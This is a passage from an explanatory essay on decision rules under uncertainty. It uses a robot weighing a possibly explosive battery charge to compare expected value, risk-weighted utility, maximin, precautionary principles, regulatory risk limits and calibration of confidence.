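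−1,900 + 2,000p² > 0,

which means p² > 0.95, or p > 97.5%. At 95% confidence, the risk-weighted value of charging is −95.

When the threshold is high, squaring the probability roughly halves the acceptable chance of an explosion. In the people version, that chance falls from 1 in 50,001 to about 1 in 100,000. The threshold for the metal box rises only to 91.3%, so the robot still charges there.

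Buchak's rule suits someone who will face a choice only once and so will get one result, not an average. It seems reasonable for two people in that position to agree about every probability and every value, yet differ in how much they care about the worst case. Assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the last cannot easily capture this difference. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if someone maximises expected utility and would turn down an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so ordinary reluctance about small bets needs some other explanation.

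But the rule can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technician has left a charged spare, which would give the robot its 100 without any risk. If there is no spare, the robot will have to decide about charging with 97% confidence. Beforehand, a plan to charge if necessary has a 98.5% chance of ending well and a risk-weighted value of −1,900 + 2,000 × 0.985², or about 40. A plan to hold back if there is no spare is worth 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the robot plans to charge. When it finds no spare, charging has a value of −1,900 + 2,000 × 0.97², or about −18, so it holds back, even though it has learned nothing new about the battery. A defender of the rule can say that the robot should keep to its plan, but then it has to charge when waiting has the higher risk-weighted value. Charging has the higher expected value both before and after the robot finds that there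 is no spare.

Under maximin, an even stricter rule, an agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of charging is −1,900 and the worst outcome of holding back is 0, so the robot must hold back unless it is completely certain that charging won't cause an explosion. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, and the answer would be the same if an explosion meant a loss of 1 and a successful charge meant a gain of a million.

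Maximin offers a guarantee even to someone who has no idea how likely an explosion is. In robot planning, that guarantee can mean giving up a much larger likely gain. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, imagines a friend who offers either one euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. Maximin says to take the euro, even if the friend is known to be rich and reliable. LaValle points out that virtually any maximin choice could also be reached by assuming certain probabilities. Those probabilities usually put most of the weight on the worst outcome. In this example, the agent would have to treat the cheque as almost certain to bounce, without any evidence for that.

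LaValle also describes a sonar that measures the distance to a wall but occasionally misses the echo. A planner that uses worst-case reasoning and includes every possible error may have to disregard the sonar entirely. The same would be true of a robot's temperature sensor, since a false reading is always possible, and no test of the battery could ever justify charging.

Maximin does badly when holding back is harmful too. In the earlier example of the robot holding a patient, it would have the robot drop the patient for certain rather than run a one-in-a-million risk of an explosion.

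| Rule, for a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,900 | Required confidence | Highest acceptable chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 97.5% | About 1 in 39 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of 2,000 | 98.4% | About 1 in 62 |
| Maximin | 100% | None |

The gap between expected value and the two moderate rules is fairly small compared with the differences between the box, the room and the crowd. A robot that is 95% confident should hold back near people under every rule in the table, so its owner doesn't have to decide first which rule is right.

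### The precautionary principle

Environmental law addresses serious harm under uncertainty with the precautionary principle. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson divide the structure shared by its many versions into a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy. If the threatened damage is bad enough and the evidence for it is strong enough, someone must take the stated precaution.

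The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The robot's owner therefore can't refuse to buy a metal box just because nobody has proved the battery dangerous, but the declaration doesn't forbid charging. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by scientists, lawyers and activists, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. On a strict reading, the robot must not charge until someone has shown that charging is safe, which 95% confidence hardly does.

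The legal scholar Cass Sunstein largely accepted the weak form, but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is paralysing because precautions also carry risks. Keeping a new drug off the market may protect patients from side effects while others die of the disease, and closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal. A principle that forbids every risky course therefore forbids these precautions too. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, an owner thinking about fires would keep the robot delivering medicine off the charger, but a patient waiting for the medicine would not consider that safe.

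Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where the principle applies. He adopted the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that those outcomes must be realistic possibilities. Under these conditions the principle does not rule out every option, because the cautious one has an acceptable worst case, but few cases meet them. A robot with a well-supported 95% has a reliable probability, so the principle doesn't apply. It might apply to a robot that prints "95%" because a programmer typed the number in. It doesn't help with the patient, since both options there could end terribly.

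Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead argued that people must apply the same standard of harm and evidence to a precaution that they use to justify it. If the standard would forbid the precaution, they have to change one or the other, and if several precautions meet the standard, they should prefer the one with fewer drawbacks. Suppose an owner's version of the principle forbids anything that could plausibly kill someone. It rules out charging beside the patient, but also any precaution that lets the patient fall, so the owner must look for a different one, such as lowering the patient first.

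Steel's answer is a better reply to the charge of paralysis than Gardiner's because it works even when every option is dangerous, but it leaves open how much evidence of danger is enough. Carter and Peterson compare a reactor whose meltdown would kill ten people with one whose meltdown would kill ten billion. It would be absurd to demand equally strong evidence before acting against each. But if the standard of evidence falls as the damage rises, someone has to decide how bad the damage is, and a developer and an environmental group may disagree. Carter and Peterson consider this a special problem for the precautionary principle. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, whom they are answering, thinks that every rule for weighing losses has the same problem and that ordinary politics can settle it. He seems right about the battery case at least, where the break-even formula already requires less evidence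 of danger as the loss grows, and someone already has to decide how large the loss is.

### Very small chances of very large losses

A precautionary principle that responded to every conceivable threat would forbid nearly everything, so Carter and Peterson suppose that any workable version must ignore extremely unlikely threats. Maximizing expected value leads to a similar problem. Say a stranger tells the robot that charging this battery will set off a chain of events with a loss of 10¹⁵. Even if the robot gives the story a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is 1,000,000, far more than the 100 it would gain, so it never charges again. If a second stranger names a larger loss from not charging, the robot has to obey the second stranger instead.

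Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the mugger can always increase the promised reward faster than Pascal's doubts grow.

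An obvious defence is to ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century that people may ignore a chance of 1 in 10,000, since a healthy man of 56 pays no attention to his roughly equal chance of dying within a day. Nicholas Smith (2014) argued that practical reasoning, like engineering, needs only finite precision. He held that for any decision there is some probability so low that an agent may rationally ignore any less likely outcome. Bradley Monton (2019) went further and argued that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He set his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion and allowed that other people's might differ.

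A robot using Buffon's threshold would ignore a 1 in 12,500 chance of killing someone and charge to gain the 100. With the standard figures, that chance lowers the expected value of charging by 400, to about −300. Monton's threshold is far too low to cause this mistake.

Any threshold also makes the value of charging jump when the probability of a loss crosses it. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of the loss in the people version subtracts about 500 from the value of charging, while a 1 in 10,001 chance subtracts nothing. The result also depends on how someone describes the danger. If charging takes two hours, a 5% chance of an explosion can be divided into 7,200 chances of about 1 in 144,000, one for each second. Ignoring each of those would mean ignoring the whole 5%. Smith and Monton therefore need a rule for grouping outcomes before the robot decides what is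 negligible.

Hayden Wilkinson gave a more general argument in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Exchanging a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly greater one looks like an improvement. Each further exchange multiplies the probability by 0.999 and again makes the benefit vastly greater. After about 20,700 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is one in a billion. If each exchange is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends with something better than the original, then the one in a billion chance is better than the certain benefit. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability.

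Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved a related result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), showing that every theory must have one of three unwelcome features. Following the theory may mean giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may mean passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or the theory may be inconsistent with the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Their argument doesn't prove that ignoring small probabilities is wrong, since each alternative is also hard to accept, but it shows that this defence against the mugger has an unwelcome consequence too.

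None of this gives the robot a reason to ignore its 5%. One chance in 20 is 500 times Buffon's threshold and a hundred trillion times Monton's. Smith set no universal figure, but an agent that ignored outcomes with a 1 in 20 chance would ignore much of ordinary life. The danger is also very different from the mugger's, because batteries do catch fire, for reasons engineers understand, and the losses in the standard figures are finite. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it, and that he would take such a chance seriously if a doctor told him he had pneumonia.

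A robot that reports a tiny probability of harm should also consider how it got the number. Carter and Peterson distinguish the probability of a harm from the probability that the estimate of it is correct. Suppose a robot's model puts the chance of an explosion at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the real chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, almost entirely because the model might be wrong. This is five times the acceptable level when people are nearby.

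### When the people at risk gain nothing

Viscusi's workers are paid for the danger they face. At $9 million per statistical life, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk brings about $900 a year in extra wages. A bystander who walks past the charger gets no such payment and may not know that the robot is there. Expected value ignores this difference because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If the robot is 99.999% confident, the owner gets the entire gain of 100, the bystander bears the entire expected loss of 50, and charging still has an expected value of 50.

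Economists who approve of such a trade often appeal to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The Environmental Protection Agency relies on it in the carbon calculations that Broome criticises. He argues that economists discredited the criterion 70 years ago and that nobody can avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. The owner's ability to pay compensation does not help the bystander if the owner never pays it.

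Paying the bystander for the risk would help. If the people-version loss stands for one death, valued at $14.2 million, then at the break-even confidence the bystander's 1 in 50,001 risk is worth $284, the same as the charge. An owner who had to pay for the risk would gain nothing at break-even and would benefit only when the robot was more confident. The required confidence would not change, but the bystander would be compensated. Payment still isn't consent, since some people would refuse the money.

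Giving every bystander a veto would go too far. Someone who gains nothing from the charge has no reason to accept any risk from it, so the robot would need 100% confidence. By the same reasoning, nobody could drive past a stranger's house. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A hospital might defend its delivery robots this way if the patients put at risk also receive the medicine. A warehouse owner would find it harder to show how the neighbours benefit.

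Bystanders may also be more cautious than the owner. Buchak has argued that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. On her view, an owner who goes by expected value when only the owner's battery is at stake should use a stricter r(p) when a stranger could die. If r(p) = p² is reasonable, the owner must accept at most half the chance of an explosion that the break-even formula would allow.

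Viscusi thinks some companies have become more dangerous because they avoid putting numbers on other people's deaths. Car makers that had weighed safety costs against deaths, valuing each death at the level of court awards, later faced huge punitive damages from juries, and he suggests that General Motors stopped doing systematic risk analysis as a result. In 2014 the US road safety regulator fined the company $35 million for failing to report a defective ignition switch. Viscusi wants companies to do the analysis using the value of a statistical life, which is much higher than the amounts those car makers had used. In the robot case, at 95% confidence, the risk to a single bystander comes to $710,000 at the government's rate, far more than the $284 the charge is worth to the owner.

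## Repeated actions and limits fixed in advance

A working robot may charge every day for years, so its owner has to consider the risk of the whole series as well as the risk of one charge. Suppose each charge has a 5% chance of causing an explosion, independently of what happened on earlier charges. The chance that n charges all go well is then 0.95ⁿ, and the chance of at least one explosion is

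1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This comes to 48.7% after 13 charges and 51.2% after 14. After 90 charges it is 99%.

An owner can also start from an acceptable total risk and work back to the risk allowed per charge. To keep the chance of any explosion to 1% over 1,000 charges, the risk per charge, q, must satisfy (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99. This gives q = 0.00001005, or about 1 in 100,000, so the robot would need 99.999% confidence each time. When the total risk is this small, dividing it by the number of charges gives nearly the same answer.

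Repetition doesn't change the break-even confidence for an agent that goes by expected value, as long as the gains and losses simply add together. A thousand charges in the metal box are worth 70,000 on average, even though about 50 of them end in an explosion. The totals become alarming when robots charge near people. Suppose 500 robots, about as many as Ocado had at Andover, each charge twice a day beside people, at the break-even risk of 1 in 50,001. They make 365,000 charges a year and cause about seven fatal explosions. By the standard figures, the gains and losses are both 36.5 million, so they cancel out. An owner who considered each charge separately might never notice that the rule allowed about seven fatal explosions a year.

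### New risks and lasting faults

The calculation above treats the risk from each charge as independent. But the robot's 5% is a credence, and it may largely reflect doubt about something that doesn't change between charges. Suppose the pack ignites on every charge if it has a fault and never ignites otherwise. If it survives the first charge, the robot can rule out the fault, so the total risk is 5% whether the robot charges it once or 1,000 times.

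This can reverse the decision in the room version, where a single charge is worth −905 on average. If the only danger is a fault that the first charge would reveal, the robot risks the 20,000 once and can then gain 100 from every later charge. Eleven charges are worth 0.95 × 1,100 − 0.05 × 20,000 = 45 on average, so a robot that expects to use the pack at least eleven times should start charging. Making the first charge in the metal box would be better still.

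The same reasoning is much harder to accept when people are nearby, because it implies that the expected gains from 2,632 charges, or about seven years of daily use, outweigh a 5% chance of killing someone on the first day.

Many faults are less predictable than this. Suppose a faulty pack ignites on 10% of charges, a sound one never does, and the robot again has a 5% credence that its pack is faulty. The risk on the first charge is then 0.5%. Each safe charge is some evidence that the pack is sound. A faulty pack would survive ten charges with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so after ten safe charges the probability of a fault is

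(0.05 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.95) = 0.0174 / 0.9674 = 1.8%.

The risk on the next charge has fallen to 0.18%. It takes 53 safe charges, all made away from people, to bring the risk below the break-even level for the people version. Even then, the result depends on the assumption that a sound pack stays sound. Real packs age, and a new fault could develop after the 53rd charge.

| Source of the danger | 1 charge | 10 charges | 1,000 charges |
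|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% risk on every charge | 5% | 40.1% | Almost 100% |
| 5% chance of a fault that always ignites | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent 0.5% risk on every charge | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 5% chance of a fault that ignites on 10% of charges | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5% |

Several robots can also share the same fault. Suppose 100 robots carry packs from one batch, and there is a 5% chance that the whole batch has a fault that always makes the packs explode. The owner should expect five explosions on average, the same as if each pack had an independent 5% risk. But independent risks would make at least one explosion almost certain and 100 practically impossible, while the shared fault gives a 95% chance of no explosions and a 5% chance that every pack explodes.

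Backup systems have the same weakness. If two fire alarms each miss one fire in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they will both miss the same fire once in a million fires. But if they share a power cable, one break can disable both. When an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, treats the set as a single failure.

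Physicists have made mistakes about accumulation too. Around 2000, critics asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that the bound did not support this claim. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each independently carried a risk equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. The true total could be far lower if the doubt is mostly about whether such particles can exist, but showing this would require a separate argument.

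### Why institutions fix limits

A hard limit is a ceiling on the probability of a harm that no benefit may override. An owner could set one at 1 in 100,000 per charge and refuse to reconsider it when the robot was busy. The main reason to fix a limit in advance is that the people who calculate case by case often want to go ahead. Kent objected that the acceptable risk from the collider had depended on the personal standards of scientists chosen by those running the facility. He wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds well before any risky experiment, with the participation of experts who had no stake in it. Otherwise, he argued, people could reasonably see an assurance that the risk seems low as public relations.

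Publishing a limit also lets the people exposed to a risk argue about the limit. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE quotes his view that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. Slides from 2014 by IAASS, an international association for space safety, list publication "in advance of any use" among its principles for launch limits.

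Regulators state their limits in different units, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Activity | Harm | Limit or goal | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft systems | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion | Average probability per flight hour |
| US space launch | Casualties among the whole public | 0.0001 | Expected casualties per launch |
| US space launch | Casualty to any one member of the public | 1 in a million | Probability per launch |
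| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Frequency per reactor per year |
| US nuclear plants | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | Frequency per reactor per year |
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Probability per person per year |
| British workplaces | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Probability per person per year |

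The aviation figure comes from dividing a total risk into shares, much as the battery owner divided 1% among 1,000 charges. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted to keep the total risk from systems below 1 in 10 million per hour. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk, 1 in a billion per hour.

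FAA guidance still uses this number for failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe failures may be more frequent, up to about 1 in 10 million per hour for "hazardous" ones and 1 in 100,000 for "major" ones. So the required confidence rises with the loss, as in the break-even formula, but in large steps. Meeting the number isn't enough for approval. No single failure may be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions, and a calculated 1 in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

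For space launches, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets separate limits on the risk to the public as a whole and to each person. Both are needed because a collective limit alone would let an operator concentrate the permitted risk on one household, while an individual limit alone would let an operator expose millions of people to a small risk each. The regulation also requires protection against rare but severe accidents. An operator can comply by using a system for aborting the flight, by relying on demonstrated reliability, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. A battery with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 50 people would satisfy the collective and individual limits but fail this last test by a factor of 50,000.

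A limit set in advance can still change. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee that reviewed the launch regulations has recommended reviewing the risk criteria and redefining the protection against high-consequence events. An operator can argue for a looser limit in a review like this, without the pressure of a particular launch.

The nuclear figures come from a compilation in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025). It gives stricter figures for France and Russia, 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in 10 million for a large release. The American figures are policy goals, not legal limits. Risk also adds up across reactors. If 100 reactors each just met the American goal for core damage, the chance of an accident in at least one of them would be about 1% each year.

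HSE first set out its approach for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limits cover repeated actions because they apply to a person's risk over a year. If the same bystander is beside the charger for 365 charges a year, each charge may carry at most a 1 in 3.65 million risk of killing that person to stay within the annual limit of 1 in 10,000. At the break-even level of 1 in 50,001 per charge, the bystander's annual risk would be about 1 in 137, or 73 times the limit.

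### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists, that gave an answer of sorts to Rudner's question about the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells the story. Robert Oppenheimer told Compton he worried that a bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Compton decided that the work should continue only if the chance was less than three in a million, and the scientists' estimate was supposedly lower. He told Buck that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity, so the limit was to hold even if that meant losing the war.

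Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report, classified until 1973, which concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere even on very generous assumptions about its temperature. But Kent found no estimate of the probability of catastrophe in the report, and nothing from which anyone could derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

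It is less clear whether Compton stated the limit at all. Kent thinks Compton probably did, because he never corrected Buck in public, though he had only three years to do so before he died. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. The evidence therefore supports the claims that Buck reported a limit and that scientists did a safety calculation, but not that they calculated a risk of just under three in a million.

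If Compton did set that limit, it was lenient. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent argued that, even on risk-tolerant assumptions, the risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards.

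### Objections and mixed rules

A hard limit ignores the purpose of an action. Suppose the owner's limit on the risk of killing a bystander is 1 in 100,000, and the robot must charge before it can bring medicine to a patient who otherwise has a 1 in 10 chance of dying. If charging carries a 1 in 90,000 risk to the bystander, the limit forbids it, and the robot leaves the patient in much greater danger to spare the bystander a tiny risk. The limit can also be too permissive. It allows charging at a risk of 1 in 110,000, even if moving the charger a few metres would halve that risk with no drawback.

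Regulators often consider costs and benefits when they set the limits. HSE allows workers, who are paid, ten times the risk it allows the public. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones. The limit is probably looser for existing facilities because an old plant is more expensive to make safe. Considering costs and benefits makes the limits more reasonable on average, but it can't help a patient whose case nobody foresaw.

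As with the rules for ignoring small probabilities, people can get around a per-action limit by dividing the action. An owner limited to a risk of 1 in 100,000 per charge could replace a full charge that carries a 1 in 20,000 risk with ten short charges at 1 in 200,000 each. A launch operator who spreads a cargo over ten rockets gets ten times the allowance. The aviation figure is based on at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so an aircraft with 1,000 could meet the limit for each and have ten times the intended total risk. Annual limits are harder to evade, although two owners who charge robots beside the same person might each claim the full allowance.

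HSE answers the first objection by combining a ceiling on risk with a duty to keep reducing it. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power that defined three regions of risk. Risks above the ceiling are unacceptable, and those below about 1 in a million per year for an individual are broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under British law, this means that whoever creates the risk must reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

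Suppose a bystander's annual risk of death from the charger is 1 in 100,000, which is in the middle region. At $14.2 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth $142 a year. The owner would have to buy a $100 shield, and probably a $200 one too, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. This requirement covers a robot that stays under the ceiling but could easily be safer, but it doesn't help a patient whose medicine requires a risk above the ceiling.

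Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, propose a different combination for software agents that act on stored information, such as an old shipping address. An agent may proceed only if

R ≤ min(δ, κ) and H ≤ ε.

Here R is the expected loss from proceeding and κ is the loss from abstaining. H is the probability of serious harm, meaning a loss greater than δ, and ε is the highest acceptable value of H. The agent abstains unless R is no greater than κ and both R and H are within fixed limits.

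For the battery, we can measure every loss relative to a good charge. The loss from abstaining is then 100, and the loss from an explosion is its damage plus the missed 100. Let δ be 1,000 and ε be 1 in a million. In the metal box at 95% confidence, the expected loss from charging is 0.05 × 600 = 30, and no possible loss exceeds 1,000, so the robot charges. In the room, the expected loss from charging is 1,005, so it abstains. Near people at 99.999% confidence, the expected loss from charging is only about 50, so a robot using expected value alone would charge. But the chance of serious harm is 1 in 100,000, ten times the ceiling ε, so under the mixed rule the robot abstains.

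Wang and colleagues tested a system built on this rule in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. When the agent always went ahead, its actions were harmful in two thirds of the cases that the system could assess. With the system, none of its actions were harmful, but the agent acted in only 44% of cases. In a second environment, AppWorld, the system cut harmful actions from 19% to 8%. The system also rechecks stored information before acting, so these results don't show how much the two ceilings contributed.

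The rule still has both weaknesses of a hard limit. For the robot holding a patient above a bed, charging is the less harmful option, but its expected loss of about 250,000 is far above δ, so the robot lets the patient fall. The rule also judges each action separately. If every charge carried the maximum risk of one in a million, the fleet of 500 robots would have about a 31% chance of killing someone each year. To keep that chance below 1%, the owner would have to give the fleet an annual risk allowance and deduct each charge's risk from it, which leaves about 1 in 36 million per charge.

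## Checking whether 95% confidence deserves to be trusted

Every calculation so far has assumed that the robot's 95% confidence is accurate. If only 80% of packs with this rating are safe, the robot shouldn't charge even in the metal box, where the break-even confidence is 83.3%. The owner should find out exactly which claim the 95% refers to before relying on it.

### What the robot is 95% sure of

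An engineer might say "I'm 95% sure this charge will be safe" or "I'm 95% sure that packs like this fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 charges." The second claim sounds far more reassuring, but it leaves a 5% chance that the failure rate is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues worked out the consequence for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the doubt about the claim. At worst, the system fails at exactly the rate y if the claim is true, and fails every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next use is then

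(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this comes to 0.050095, or about 5.01%. In the worst case, being 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 guarantees no more than being 95% sure of success. Claiming a lower rate wouldn't help, since even a claimed rate of zero leaves a 5% chance of failure. To reach roughly the break-even level near people, the engineer would need to be 99.999% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

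Few engineers would believe that a pack is either almost perfect or certain to explode, and a history of safe charges rules out the second possibility. Suppose the engineer was 95% sure of the 1 in 10,000 claim when the pack was new, and it has since survived 100 charges without its failure rate changing. If the claim is wrong, the failure rate that now adds the most risk is about 1%, because a pack with a much higher rate would probably have failed by now. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an explosion on the next charge is then at most about 1 in 3,500.

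### Several judgements that must all be right

A 95% judgement may also cover only part of what has to go right. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the cells are sound, 95% sure that the charger supplies the right voltage, and 95% sure that the sensor that stops an overheating charge works. If a safe charge requires all three and the judgements are independent, the robot's confidence in a safe charge should be

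0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%.

Charging in the metal box is then worth about 14, not 70. A fourth requirement at 95% would lower the combined confidence to 81.5%, and the robot should hold back. To be 95% sure of three things together, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each.

The judgements may not be independent, but this can't lower the combined confidence much. The three 5% doubts add up to at most 15%, which leaves at least 85%. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) use the same bound in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* to combine confidence in the positions of two satellites. If a single cause would undermine all three judgements, the combined figure could be as high as 95%.

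Designers of voice assistants face this problem. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* that an assistant acts correctly only if the speech was meant for it, the speaker had the authority to ask, and it heard the words correctly. Confidence in the transcript covers only the last of these conditions. They cite preliminary results for an audio model that picked the right tool in 96–97% of ordinary cases, but stayed silent in only 1% of cases when the same command came from a different speaker. In their own tests on recorded audio, adding a separate step that weighed all the conditions cut the share of overheard talk that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. Similarly, a robot that prints "95%" after checking only its cells has left out the charger.

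### Testing calibration

To test calibration, the owner records each of the robot's judgements before learning the outcome, then counts the errors among those made at 95% confidence. A well-calibrated robot should make about 5 errors in 100 such judgements. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.2, so anything from 3 to 7 errors would be unsurprising.

A hundred judgements will usually show if a robot is right only 80% of the time, since it should make about 20 errors, but they are too few to distinguish 95% accuracy from 98%. A robot that is right 98% of the time has an 18% chance of making exactly three errors in 100 judgements, and one that is right 95% of the time has a 14% chance. The owner would need roughly 400 judgements to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction.

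The robot's decisions can distort the record. If it charges only the packs it rates as safe, nobody finds out what would have happened with the others. The owner would have to charge a random sample of rejected packs somewhere safe to learn whether the robot is too cautious.

Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the robot makes 900 judgements on mild days and gets 891 right, then makes 100 on freezing days and gets 59 right. It has been right in exactly 95% of all cases, but its 59% accuracy on freezing days is so low that it should not charge on those days, even in the box.

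A robot can be calibrated without examining any batteries. If 95% of the packs in a warehouse are sound, a robot that reports 95% confidence that each pack is sound will be calibrated across the warehouse, but it will never pick out a bad pack. So good calibration doesn't guarantee that a robot will report lower confidence for a dangerous battery than for a safe one.

### How often confident people are wrong

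The robot's 95% may have come from a person, and people's stated confidence can be too high. In the 1977 paper *Knowing with Certainty*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose between two answers and stated the odds that they had chosen correctly. Some questions asked which of two causes of death was more common. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% confidence, they were right about 73% of the time. If an engineer were this overconfident, even a reported 99% would be too low for the metal box.

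People do even worse when they have to give a range. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true answer to general-knowledge questions. About 20 answers in 1,000 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. In the 1970s Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven geotechnical engineers to predict how much extra height would make a test embankment collapse, and to give a range they were 50% sure of. None of the seven ranges contained the extra height that made it collapse.

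Studies in finance have larger and more recent samples. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, used ten years of surveys in which financial executives gave ranges they were 80% confident would contain stock-market returns. The returns fell inside only 36% of the ranges. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore reported in 2024 that professional economic forecasters in a long-running American survey were 53% confident in their forecasts on average but were right 23% of the time.

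Some of this overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. Researchers who pick tricky questions will find people overconfident, and people are often underconfident about easy ones. When Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting (1991) asked people which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, the overconfidence disappeared. Moore and colleagues (2017) studied a three-year forecasting tournament in which thousands of people predicted political events. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, although they were more overconfident in their most confident forecasts. Training reduced their overconfidence.

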